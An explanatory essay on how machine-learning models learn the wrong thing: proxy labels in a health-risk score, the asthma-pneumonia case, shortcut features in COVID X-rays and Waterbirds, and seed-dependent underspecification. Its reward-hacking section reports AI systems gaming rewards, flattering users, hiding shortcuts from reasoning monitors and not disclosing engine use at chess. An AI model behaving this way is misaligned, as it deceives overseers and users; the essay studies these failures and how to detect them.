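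A further experiment provides the strongest evidence that the problem was the label. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% under the model that predicted total cost, and 26.7% under the one that predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

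Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have given 26.9%.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since people who see doctors less often probably get fewer diagnoses. But the laboratory results supported the same conclusion, since at a given score Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anemia. Cost was an understandable choice of label because the program existed partly to save money. If saving money had been its only purpose, predicting cost might have been right, just as the background rule was right for a warehouse that would never move its bench and mat.

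### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home with antibiotics. About 10% of pneumonia patients die, according to Caruana (2017), who worked on the project.

Neural networks were the most accurate at predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Summarizing the research, Verma and Gill (2021) report a score of 0.86 for neural networks and 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. But another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at *lower* risk of death than others.

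The pattern was real. Caruana explains that doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia very high-risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek care sooner. The treatment worked well enough that fewer of them died.

Every label in these data could be correct, because each one recorded whether the patient had died. The trouble is that the hospital needed a different probability from the one the records could supply:

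- in the records: P(death | asthma, the care that asthmatics received)
- for the decision: P(death | asthma, treatment at home)

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the records would predict a 5% risk of death for asthmatics, lower than for other patients. A hospital that trusted the model would send asthmatics home, where 20% would die. The same-source test would confirm the 5%, because the asthmatics in the test data had intensive care too. Adding records from another million patients would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

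The project team decided neural networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression. Verma and Gill note that its weight for asthma was easy to adjust. That fix requires somebody to notice the problem first. Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes a later model that displayed the effect of each risk factor. In that model, chest pain and heart disease also falsely appeared to lower risk. Caruana believes the 1990s neural network had learned these patterns too, but nobody knew because the rule-based method had not produced rules about them.

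One could also call asthma a spurious feature, since its link to survival would break once hospitals acted on the predictions. But describing the problem in terms of labels helps identify what is missing. In the cost case, the hospital's files already contained a better label. Here, no file recorded what would have happened to an asthmatic at home, so the correction had to come from medical knowledge or evidence about the effects of treatment.

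### Rewards for the wrong behavior

A reward can also be a proxy, and it carries an added risk because a reinforcement learning agent generates its own experience instead of learning from a fixed dataset. Training can therefore lead the agent to the situations where the reward differs from what the designers want. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the system earns a high reward through behavior the designers did not want.

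A classic example is the agent OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI wanted it to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon and circled there, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% higher than human players on average without finishing the race. More training with the same scoring would have made the agent better at circling.

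Rewards based on people's reactions can go wrong less visibly. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combined several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

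Before release, the model scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. But such trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and that feedback was also part of the reward. The trial therefore had much the same weakness as a test labeled by the warehouse crew, because a model that had learned to please users would do well on it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy and released the model because the trial users had responded well.

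It is uncertain how much the new signal contributed. OpenAI presented its account as an early assessment, and several of the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have played a part. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said the update relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't account enough for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comment appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

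In October 2026, Google's safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model described a training run that put pressure on the wrong thing, the model's written reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Training directly on this reasoning, the text a model produces while it works toward an answer, can teach the model to stop mentioning shortcuts while still using them.

During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The proportion of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

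This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. But there is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the graders could not see the reasoning.

Other kinds of training pressure may have similar effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training openly available models with a common penalty for drifting far from their starting behavior. The models still learned to hack the reward, but their written reasoning misleadingly described an honest attempt at the problem. Baum (2026) argues more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when an imperfect monitor triggers the penalties, training can favor violations the monitor misses.

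### How to find the fault

Having a second group relabel a random sample reveals labeling errors. The group should work from a description of what the designers want, without seeing the first labels or the first group's instructions, or it may repeat the same mistake. What kinds of objects the two groups disagree on is as informative as how often they disagree. In the warehouse, disagreements spread evenly over all kinds of objects would suggest carelessness, while disagreements nearly all about large objects would suggest that someone had misread an instruction.

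The sample can be small if the fault is common. With 20% of the crew's labels reversed, a random sample of 30 photographs would include no reversed labels about once in 800 attempts. If a fault affected only 1% of photographs, a sample of 30 would miss it about three times in four, and a 95% chance of including at least one case would require about 300 photographs. Rare but important kinds of example therefore need their own samples.

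Relabeling of this kind doesn't help if every record is accurate. Rechecking the hospital's bills, for example, would have confirmed them. To test a proxy, developers need a more direct measure of the quantity they want, at least for some cases, and need to compare that measure across groups at the same predicted score. An overall correlation is too weak a check. The cost label would have passed it, because sicker people generally get more care, so health costs and health needs are highly correlated.

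With rewards, the comparison has to continue throughout training, because a proxy that works early on may fail once the model learns to exploit it. Developers can save copies of the model at intervals and measure the reward for each one, along with the outcome they want on a sample of tasks. If the reward keeps rising while the outcome levels off or gets worse, the reward no longer tracks the outcome. In the boat race, counting finished laps would have been enough to reveal this. In Google's run, the frequency of words about shortcuts suggested progress, while the solutions themselves showed the opposite.

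A divergence does not show which part of a complicated reward caused it. OpenAI had tested its changes one at a time, and the problem appeared when it combined them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. This method could narrow the search for the cause, provided somebody has thought to measure the trait.

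The desired outcome may also get harder to measure as systems improve. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that as the company scaled up reinforcement learning, agents discovered more complex reward hacks that were harder to detect. Cheating need not become more frequent, however. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Any measured rate of cheating depends on how well the testers recognize it.

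### What an audit cannot settle

Correct labels don't guarantee that a model learns what the designers intended. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers rewarded a model only for programs that avoided special-casing, which means handling particular inputs separately instead of solving the general problem. An audit of the rewarded programs would have found nothing wrong. But in many of the rewarded attempts, the model had considered special-casing in its reasoning. Training reinforced that reasoning too, and the model special-cased more afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether the reward or the generalization is at fault in such cases.

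An audit also assumes that there is a right label to compare with. If the warehouse receives a box with heavily rounded corners, careful inspectors may disagree about whether it is "square", and asking more inspectors will measure the disagreement but not resolve it. Benchmark answer keys can have the same problem. The warehouse could record the split, such as three votes to two, or choose the label based on what the categories are for. If round objects go into tubes and the box won't fit in one, it should count as square.

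This choice was harder for the health program. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge there is "no single, precise way" to measure health. They could defend using total cost, avoidable cost or chronic conditions as the label, and the models trained on these labels made highly correlated predictions. Yet the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group varied almost twofold between models. Better measurement can inform the choice of label, but someone still has to decide whom the program should help.

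Even the label "reward hacking" is open to dispute. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test that asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to show its ability at chess. The model used a chess engine, a separate program that finds strong moves, in all 20 attempts. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five attempts and lost every game. Five attempts are few, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the wording of the task accounted for much of the behavior. The ambiguity doesn't explain why the model never disclosed in its final answer that it had used the engine in the original 20 attempts.

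## Does the model rely on a feature that predicts only in the training data?

Even when every label is correct, a model can learn to predict the labels from the wrong feature, as with the warehouse's background rule in case C. This isn't overfitting, because a spurious feature predicts the label throughout the training distribution, including in examples the model has never seen, so the same-source score stays high. Bell and Wang observe that researchers still call a model overfit when it relies on correlations that don't hold at test time. That usage can lead people to try the wrong repair, such as collecting more examples from the same source.

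### What makes a feature spurious

Whether the warehouse's background is spurious depends on where the model must work. Researchers also use other standards for calling a feature spurious. Bell and Wang counted how often each standard appears in 287 machine-learning papers, many of which used more than one.

| Standard | A feature is spurious if | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | its link to the label fails on unseen data | 126 |
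| Relevance | it has nothing to do with the task | 104 |
| Harmfulness | using it does social or ethical harm | 80 |
| Human-likeness | a person doing the task would not use it | 53 |
| Causality | its link to the label is not causal | 12 |

Sometimes all the standards give the same answer. Bell and Wang discuss a network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognize a metal token that X-ray technicians place on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals put it in slightly different positions, and some hospitals have more pneumonia patients than others. The token doesn't cause pneumonia, no doctor would diagnose from it, and the rule could fail dangerously at another hospital.

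A feature can be harmful even when its correlation with the label is stable. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so the mention of such a group in a comment predicts abuse, and this correlation is stable. But a filter that uses it will also block innocent comments that mention those groups. In a well-known collection of celebrity photographs, on the other hand, 95% of the blond people are women, so a classifier of hair color tends to use gender too. Researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, although Bell and Wang doubt that it does much harm.

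Of these standards, generalizability is the easiest to test, because one can choose a new setting and measure accuracy there. The result depends on the setting, so a feature might predict well on images from another city but poorly on images from another continent. No function predicts well in every possible setting, because one can construct a setting that breaks any given correlation. Bell and Wang find that papers rarely specify the intended settings.

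### When the most accurate rule has to use the feature

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish spurious features that a model must use to get the best same-source score from those it merely can use. Let Y be the label, A the suspect feature and C the features that the designers want the model to use. If, in the training distribution,

Pr(Y | C, A) = Pr(Y | C)

then A adds no information once C is known. A model can ignore A at no cost, so A is only an available shortcut, like the background in cases D and E. If the two sides differ, a model that ignores A makes worse predictions on data from the training source. This is the structural conflict of case C.

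Surgical ink is a medical example of structural conflict. Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancerous, and the marks appear in the photographs used to train skin-cancer classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network that relied heavily on these marks. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that several benign moles were classified as more serious when the skin beside them was marked, which significantly increased false alarms.

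The marks carry information that the rest of the picture may lack, because a doctor can feel a lesion and ask about its history. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of lesions that look identical in photographs are cancerous, and that doctors mark 80% of the cancerous ones and 20% of the benign ones. Then 63% of the marked lesions are cancerous, compared with 10% of the unmarked ones, so the most accurate model for these data assigns the two groups different risks. If a clinic then uses the model to screen patients before any doctor has examined them, none of the lesions are marked, and the model assigns a 10% risk to lesions whose true risk is 30%.

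Here the developers have to change the data or accept a lower same-source score. They could photograph lesions before anyone marks them, or crop the marks out. The best prediction for the lookalike lesions would then be 30%, which is correct. D'Amour and colleagues also mention methods that look for relationships that hold across data from several environments, which could help if clinics have different marking habits. Picking the model with the best same-source score would make the problem worse, because models that use the ink score higher.

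If the shortcut is merely available, the intended rule already scores as well as any other on data from the training source, and the developers only need a way to select it over the shortcut. They might add a modest number of photographs in which shape and background disagree, or use a training procedure that favors shape. D'Amour and colleagues expect that such preferences need not lower that score. Retraining with different random seeds may also produce a model that relies on shape.

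### Recognizing the source of an X-ray instead of the disease

In 2020, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Images of the new disease were scarce, so the groups typically took positive cases from one collection and negative cases from another. Joseph Janizek, who later helped examine these systems, calls this "worst-case confounding" in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School. Every systematic difference between the collections predicts the diagnosis, so a network can score well by recognizing which collection an image came from.

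DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. They combined 408 X-rays, gathered from figures in scientific publications and from websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. They built a second dataset from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts because all its images came from one region. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

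As with the pneumonia models, the score is the chance that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on one training set scored 0.992 on new images from the same source and 0.76 on the other dataset. With the other training set, the scores were 0.995 and 0.70. Moving to new hospitals therefore removed roughly half of the networks' advantage over guessing in the first case and 60% in the second.

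The Valencia images evidently had shortcuts too. The positive and negative cases came from separate repositories, and 58.1% of the images in the positive repository were front-to-back views, compared with 4.7% in the negative one.

DeGrave and colleagues also checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better at new hospitals, so excess capacity probably didn't cause it. The labels might also have meant different things in different datasets. Published X-rays probably tend to show visible disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient's lungs can look normal. But the drop persisted when the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

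The team used *saliency maps* to find the shortcuts. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, the image edges, and the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19.

The researchers then trained a separate image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as real disease would, but it frequently added or removed side markers and altered the borders too. The original networks reliably assigned the altered images to the new class.

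It is unclear how much harm such systems did. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, so that a model can't infer the diagnosis from the institution. Collecting more images without this change is a weaker remedy, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that more data do not necessarily prevent shortcut learning.

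### Birds on the wrong background

With real X-rays, researchers have to work out what the shortcuts are. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset with a known shortcut, the background. They made this dataset, called Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. Only 56 images showed a waterbird on land.

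In the test images, each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy separately for the four combinations of bird and background, then averaged the four accuracies, weighting each by its combination's share of the training data. This average estimates accuracy on new images from the same source as the training data. The lowest of the four accuracies is the *worst-group accuracy*. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, in several ways.

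| Training method | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| One pass over the data | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Strong penalty, worst group prioritized | 96.6% | 97.5% | 84.6% |

The standard model both relies on spurious features and overfits. In its worst group, it classified every training image correctly but only 60% of the test images, a 40-point gap that the average conceals. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens. A network learns a simple rule that fits most of the data and memorizes the exceptions. Its training error can then reach zero, so training no longer pushes it toward a better rule.

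The next two rows separate overfitting from reliance on the background. A strong penalty and a short training run are both standard remedies for overfitting, and both reduced it here. The worst group's gap shrank to 14 points with the penalty and to less than one point with the short run. But the group's test accuracy fell to 21.3% and 6.7%, respectively. The models could no longer memorize the exceptions, and they still relied on the background.

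In the last row, the researchers also trained the model to minimize the error of whichever group was currently doing worst, rather than the average error. This method still needs the strong penalty, because a model that has memorized the training data has no errors left in any group. It also requires someone to record the background of every training image.

A network that relies on the background can still have learned to recognize birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the same kinds of birds against plain gray. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on gray ones. With a 100% correlation, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds against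 gray reached 95.5%, so the other two had learned to recognize birds almost as well but gave the background too much weight when both were present.

This suggested a repair that needs little retraining. An image network's early layers turn the picture into a list of features, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them to reach a decision. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network as usual, then replaced its last layer with one fitted on a small set of held-out images in which all four groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The starting figure is higher than Sagawa and colleagues' 60.0% because training settings differed. In the celebrity photographs, the same repair raised worst-group accuracy on a hair-color task from 46.9% to 88.3%.

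The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which could have taught them about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining, using images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. Even networks that misclassified every image where the digit and picture conflicted had often learned the harder feature. But when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the harder pictures were of cars and trucks, training a new last layer could not recover the harder feature with high accuracy.

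The repair also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, which complicates the distinction between structural conflicts and available shortcuts. In principle, the bird alone determines the label, so the background is only an available shortcut. But a network that sometimes misidentifies birds is more accurate on the training mix if it also uses the background. A structural conflict can therefore arise because the model can't reliably recognize the intended feature, even when the image contains enough information.

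### Shortcuts in text and in written reasoning

Language models learn shortcuts from the wording of their training data. Sagawa and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, on deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. The people who wrote the examples often used words like "never" and "nobody" in contradictions, so those words predicted the answer. The model's accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% on its worst group.

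More recently, *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) studied the detection of fake news and sarcasm in three languages, including Urdu, and found that models used a shortcut as simple as the length of the text. The usual practice of training on 80% of a dataset and testing on the other 20% cannot reveal this, because both parts come from the same source. The paper recommends also testing on a different dataset, without further training, and on data that control for length.

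When a model writes out its reasoning, a shortcut can affect the reasoning as well as the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that mentions a famous professor's preferred answer. A model may adopt that answer, right or wrong, and then write a justification for it. To study this, the researchers trained models on synthetic arithmetic problems with worked steps. In some problems, a particular number took one of three values that were directly correlated with the solution. Throughout training, the models relied more on skipping steps in those problems. These small experiments show that ordinary training is enough to produce the behavior, but not how often it occurs in large commercial models.

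Some researchers try to remove a model's reliance on such a feature after training. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for images, and *SWEET* (2026) proposes editing a language model's weights to reduce its use of spurious features in reasoning.

### Scoring by subgroup

Anyone who suspects a particular feature can check by splitting the test results:

1. Record the suspect feature for every test example, such as whether the background is the bench or the mat.
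2. Sort the examples into groups by feature and correct label, which gives four groups in the warehouse.
3. Measure accuracy in each group.
4. Compare the groups where the feature points to the correct label with those where it points to the wrong one.

In case C, the background rule averages 95%, but it scores 100% when the background points to the right label and 0% when it points to the wrong one. The shape rule scores 90% either way. The test should cover all the conflicting groups. If accuracy is low for round objects on the bench but not for square objects on the mat, the cause may be something other than the background, such as a kind of round object that is hard to recognize.

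Conflicting examples are often scarce. A random sample of 1,000 images with the Waterbirds training mix would include about 12 waterbirds on land, and a score of 60% on those would have a margin of error of nearly 30 points. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by creating more of the rare combinations for their test. Cases D and E have no conflicting photographs, so the warehouse would have to take some.

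The test can give false reassurance if nobody suspects the right feature. For example, grouping the COVID-19 X-rays by age might have shown similar accuracy in every group even though the networks relied on the side markers. An approximate guess can still be useful. In one experiment on the celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues gave their training method information about lipstick instead of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method used gender and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

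### Editing only the suspect feature

The other approach is to change only the suspect feature in an example and see whether the model's output changes. Since the correct label stays the same, a large change in the output means the model is using the feature. This works even when the feature and the label always go together in the available data.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost exactly one half. For the positive image, it fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so the network must have been using other features in that image.

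Any change to an image might affect the network's output, so as a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and measured the effect of each. For the positive image, no random swap lowered the output as much as swapping the marker did. For the negative image, only four of the 1,000 raised it more. This pair of images shows that the network can use the marker, but finding out how often the marker matters would require repeating the experiment on many images.

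An edit can't always remove a feature's influence without changing anything else. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that blacking out a digit doesn't necessarily remove its influence, because a "1" has fewer white pixels than a "0" and a network may treat a blank area as a "1". An edit can also accidentally change the correct answer, for instance if removing a negation reverses a sentence's meaning.

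Editing also requires a suspected feature, and edits that have no effect rule out only the features that were edited. Saliency maps and image generators can suggest features to test, and *UNMASK* (2026) combines shortcut discovery with a causal check for text classifiers. But saliency maps highlight regions of an image, so they are poorly suited to properties that affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used separate detectors for such properties and found that image sharpness and contrast could reveal the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID-19 X-rays. The detectors found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals, but those collections could still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

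Testing on data from a new source doesn't require guessing the shortcut beforehand, but it misses any shortcut that the new source shares. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over between their two datasets, and that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in both. The external scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may therefore overstate how well the networks detected disease. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but they did not measure how much each shared shortcut contributed.

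## Do equally accurate models disagree outside the training data?

In case D, equally accurate copies of the warehouse's classifier followed different rules. D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real systems. They studied *pipelines*, where a pipeline is everything that turns training data into a finished model. If R(f) is a predictor's expected error on the training distribution, the set of interest is

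F* = {predictors f that the pipeline could return, with R(f) close to the lowest achievable}

A pipeline is underspecified if F* has many members, which causes trouble when they behave differently on other data.

Statisticians had already studied similar sets. A *Rashomon set* contains all the models in a family whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest. *Predictive multiplicity* means that models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same case, so a patient's diagnosis may depend on which model the hospital uses. Unlike a Rashomon set, which depends only on the family of models and the data, F* also depends on the training procedure, because it contains only functions that training could return.

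### Two epidemics with the same beginning

Underspecification doesn't require a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a standard model that divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

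dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal that difference but not β or D separately.

Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, doubling about every three and a half days. An infectious period (D) of 7 days fits this growth, and so does one of 28 days with a lower transmission rate (β). The two versions differ in how many people each case infects at the start, which is βD, or 1 + 0.2D. They also differ in the largest share of the population infected at once, which is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD.

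| | Infectious for 7 days | Infectious for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.343 | 0.236 |
| Early growth rate, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| People infected by each early case | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Share of population infected at the peak | 22% | 56% |

A hospital planner who trusted the first version would prepare for fewer than half the patients the second version predicts. The version a computer returns depends on where its search begins. When D'Amour and colleagues changed the starting guess for D, they got a wide variety of forecasts, including two whose peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

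The simulated data came from these same equations and contained no labeling errors, so neither a misspecified model nor misspecified data can explain the problem. More case counts from the early weeks would barely help. Epidemiologists address it with other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus, which constrain D, and surveys of how often people meet, which constrain β.

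### Changing only the random seed

Nobody can calculate F* directly for a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it. They retrained each model several times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the *random seed*, a number that determines random choices such as the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal same-source scores, then compared the copies on stress tests.

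They looked for a large spread in stress-test scores that reflected systematic differences between the copies and that the small differences in same-source scores did not predict. A drop in accuracy alone doesn't count, because if every copy gets worse by the same amount, the cause may be a structural conflict, as in case C.

For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from a single version already trained on 300 million images. The stress tests included severely distorted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses.

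| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in scores between copies of ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the best and worst of 50 copies is about 11 points. Choosing the copy with the best score on ordinary images would not have helped, because those scores had no clear relationship to performance on the distorted images.

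But pixelation also lowered the ResNet-50 copies' accuracy by 56 points on average. Changing the seed explains little of that loss, because every copy lost most of those points. The BiT results show that more data and a larger network can greatly improve average performance on a stress test without removing the spread between copies.

The language experiments measured how models associated gender with professions, as well as their accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT with five different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, producing 100 models that rate how similar two sentences are. They compared the ratings for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the ratings for the same pairs with "woman" changed to "man". For each model, they calculated how closely the difference tracked the percentage of women in each profession in the United States.

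This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although the models were about equally good at the task (their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90). On a second task, finding which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, among models of entirely different types. All the models had some gendered associations, but evidently a model didn't need strong ones to score well.

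Models from the same pre-training run also tended to have similar gender correlations. A company that fine-tunes a published model may therefore inherit behavior that depends on a random seed somebody else chose. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model and shouldn't be read as a finding about its architecture or learning algorithm.

### Cameras, skin and kidneys

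The same problem appears in medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values for fine-tuning. The copies' accuracy varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test, and such a difference had a 0.7% probability of arising by chance, according to a statistical test. Two copies gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four familiar cameras but clearly different estimates for the new one. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 287 images came from the new camera.

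The evidence from a classifier of skin conditions is weaker. Accuracy seemed to vary systematically between copies of the classifier for one of the four skin types examined. Chance alone would produce a result that strong 3% of the time in a single comparison, and about one time in nine in at least one of four comparisons.

A model for predicting acute kidney injury gave clearer evidence of what the copies had learned. It used hospital records, which reflect staff routines as well as patients' health. For example, most patients have a particular blood test in the morning, but those who need closer monitoring may have it at other times. The researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Two copies that differed only in their seed were affected very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one copy were for different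 patients or times than those that changed in the other.

In a preliminary experiment, another version trained without time stamps scored as well as the original on the same-source test. So a model could do well on this data without using the time of day, but nothing in ordinary training favored such a model.

### Accuracy often does carry over

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models with similar accuracy on the training distribution often have similar accuracy on a shifted one, so same-source scores are often an excellent guide for choosing between models. They trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and much simpler methods, and plotted each model's accuracy on one distribution against its accuracy on the other. After a rescaling that stretches both ends of the accuracy scale, the points often fell close to a straight line.

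For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a line fitted to predict new-data accuracy from same-source accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. For 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, such a line explained 98.4%. Changing a model's settings, training time or number of training examples usually moved it along the line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for some shifts, a model's same-source accuracy predicts its accuracy on the new data to within one percentage point.

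This is compatible with the seed experiments, partly because Miller and colleagues mostly compared good models with bad ones, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly equal accuracy. Suppose accuracy on new images has a standard deviation of 10 points across a varied collection of models, and a line explains 99% of the variation. Individual models will still typically miss the line by about 1 point. That is too small to notice in a plot of all the models, but large compared with the 0.1 points that separated the ResNet-50 copies on ordinary images.

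Some shifts also break the pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. The variation remained after the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, so the random seed can't be the only cause. Choices such as the network's architecture probably matter too.

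*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can even produce a negative correlation between accuracy on same-source data and accuracy elsewhere. Picking the model with the best same-source score would then tend to favor one that does worse elsewhere.

Same-source accuracy is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing between models when the accuracies of earlier models have followed a linear trend on similar shifts. But a trend in average accuracy doesn't predict behavior that the average doesn't measure, such as the gender correlations in BERT.

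### Most variation on familiar data is noise

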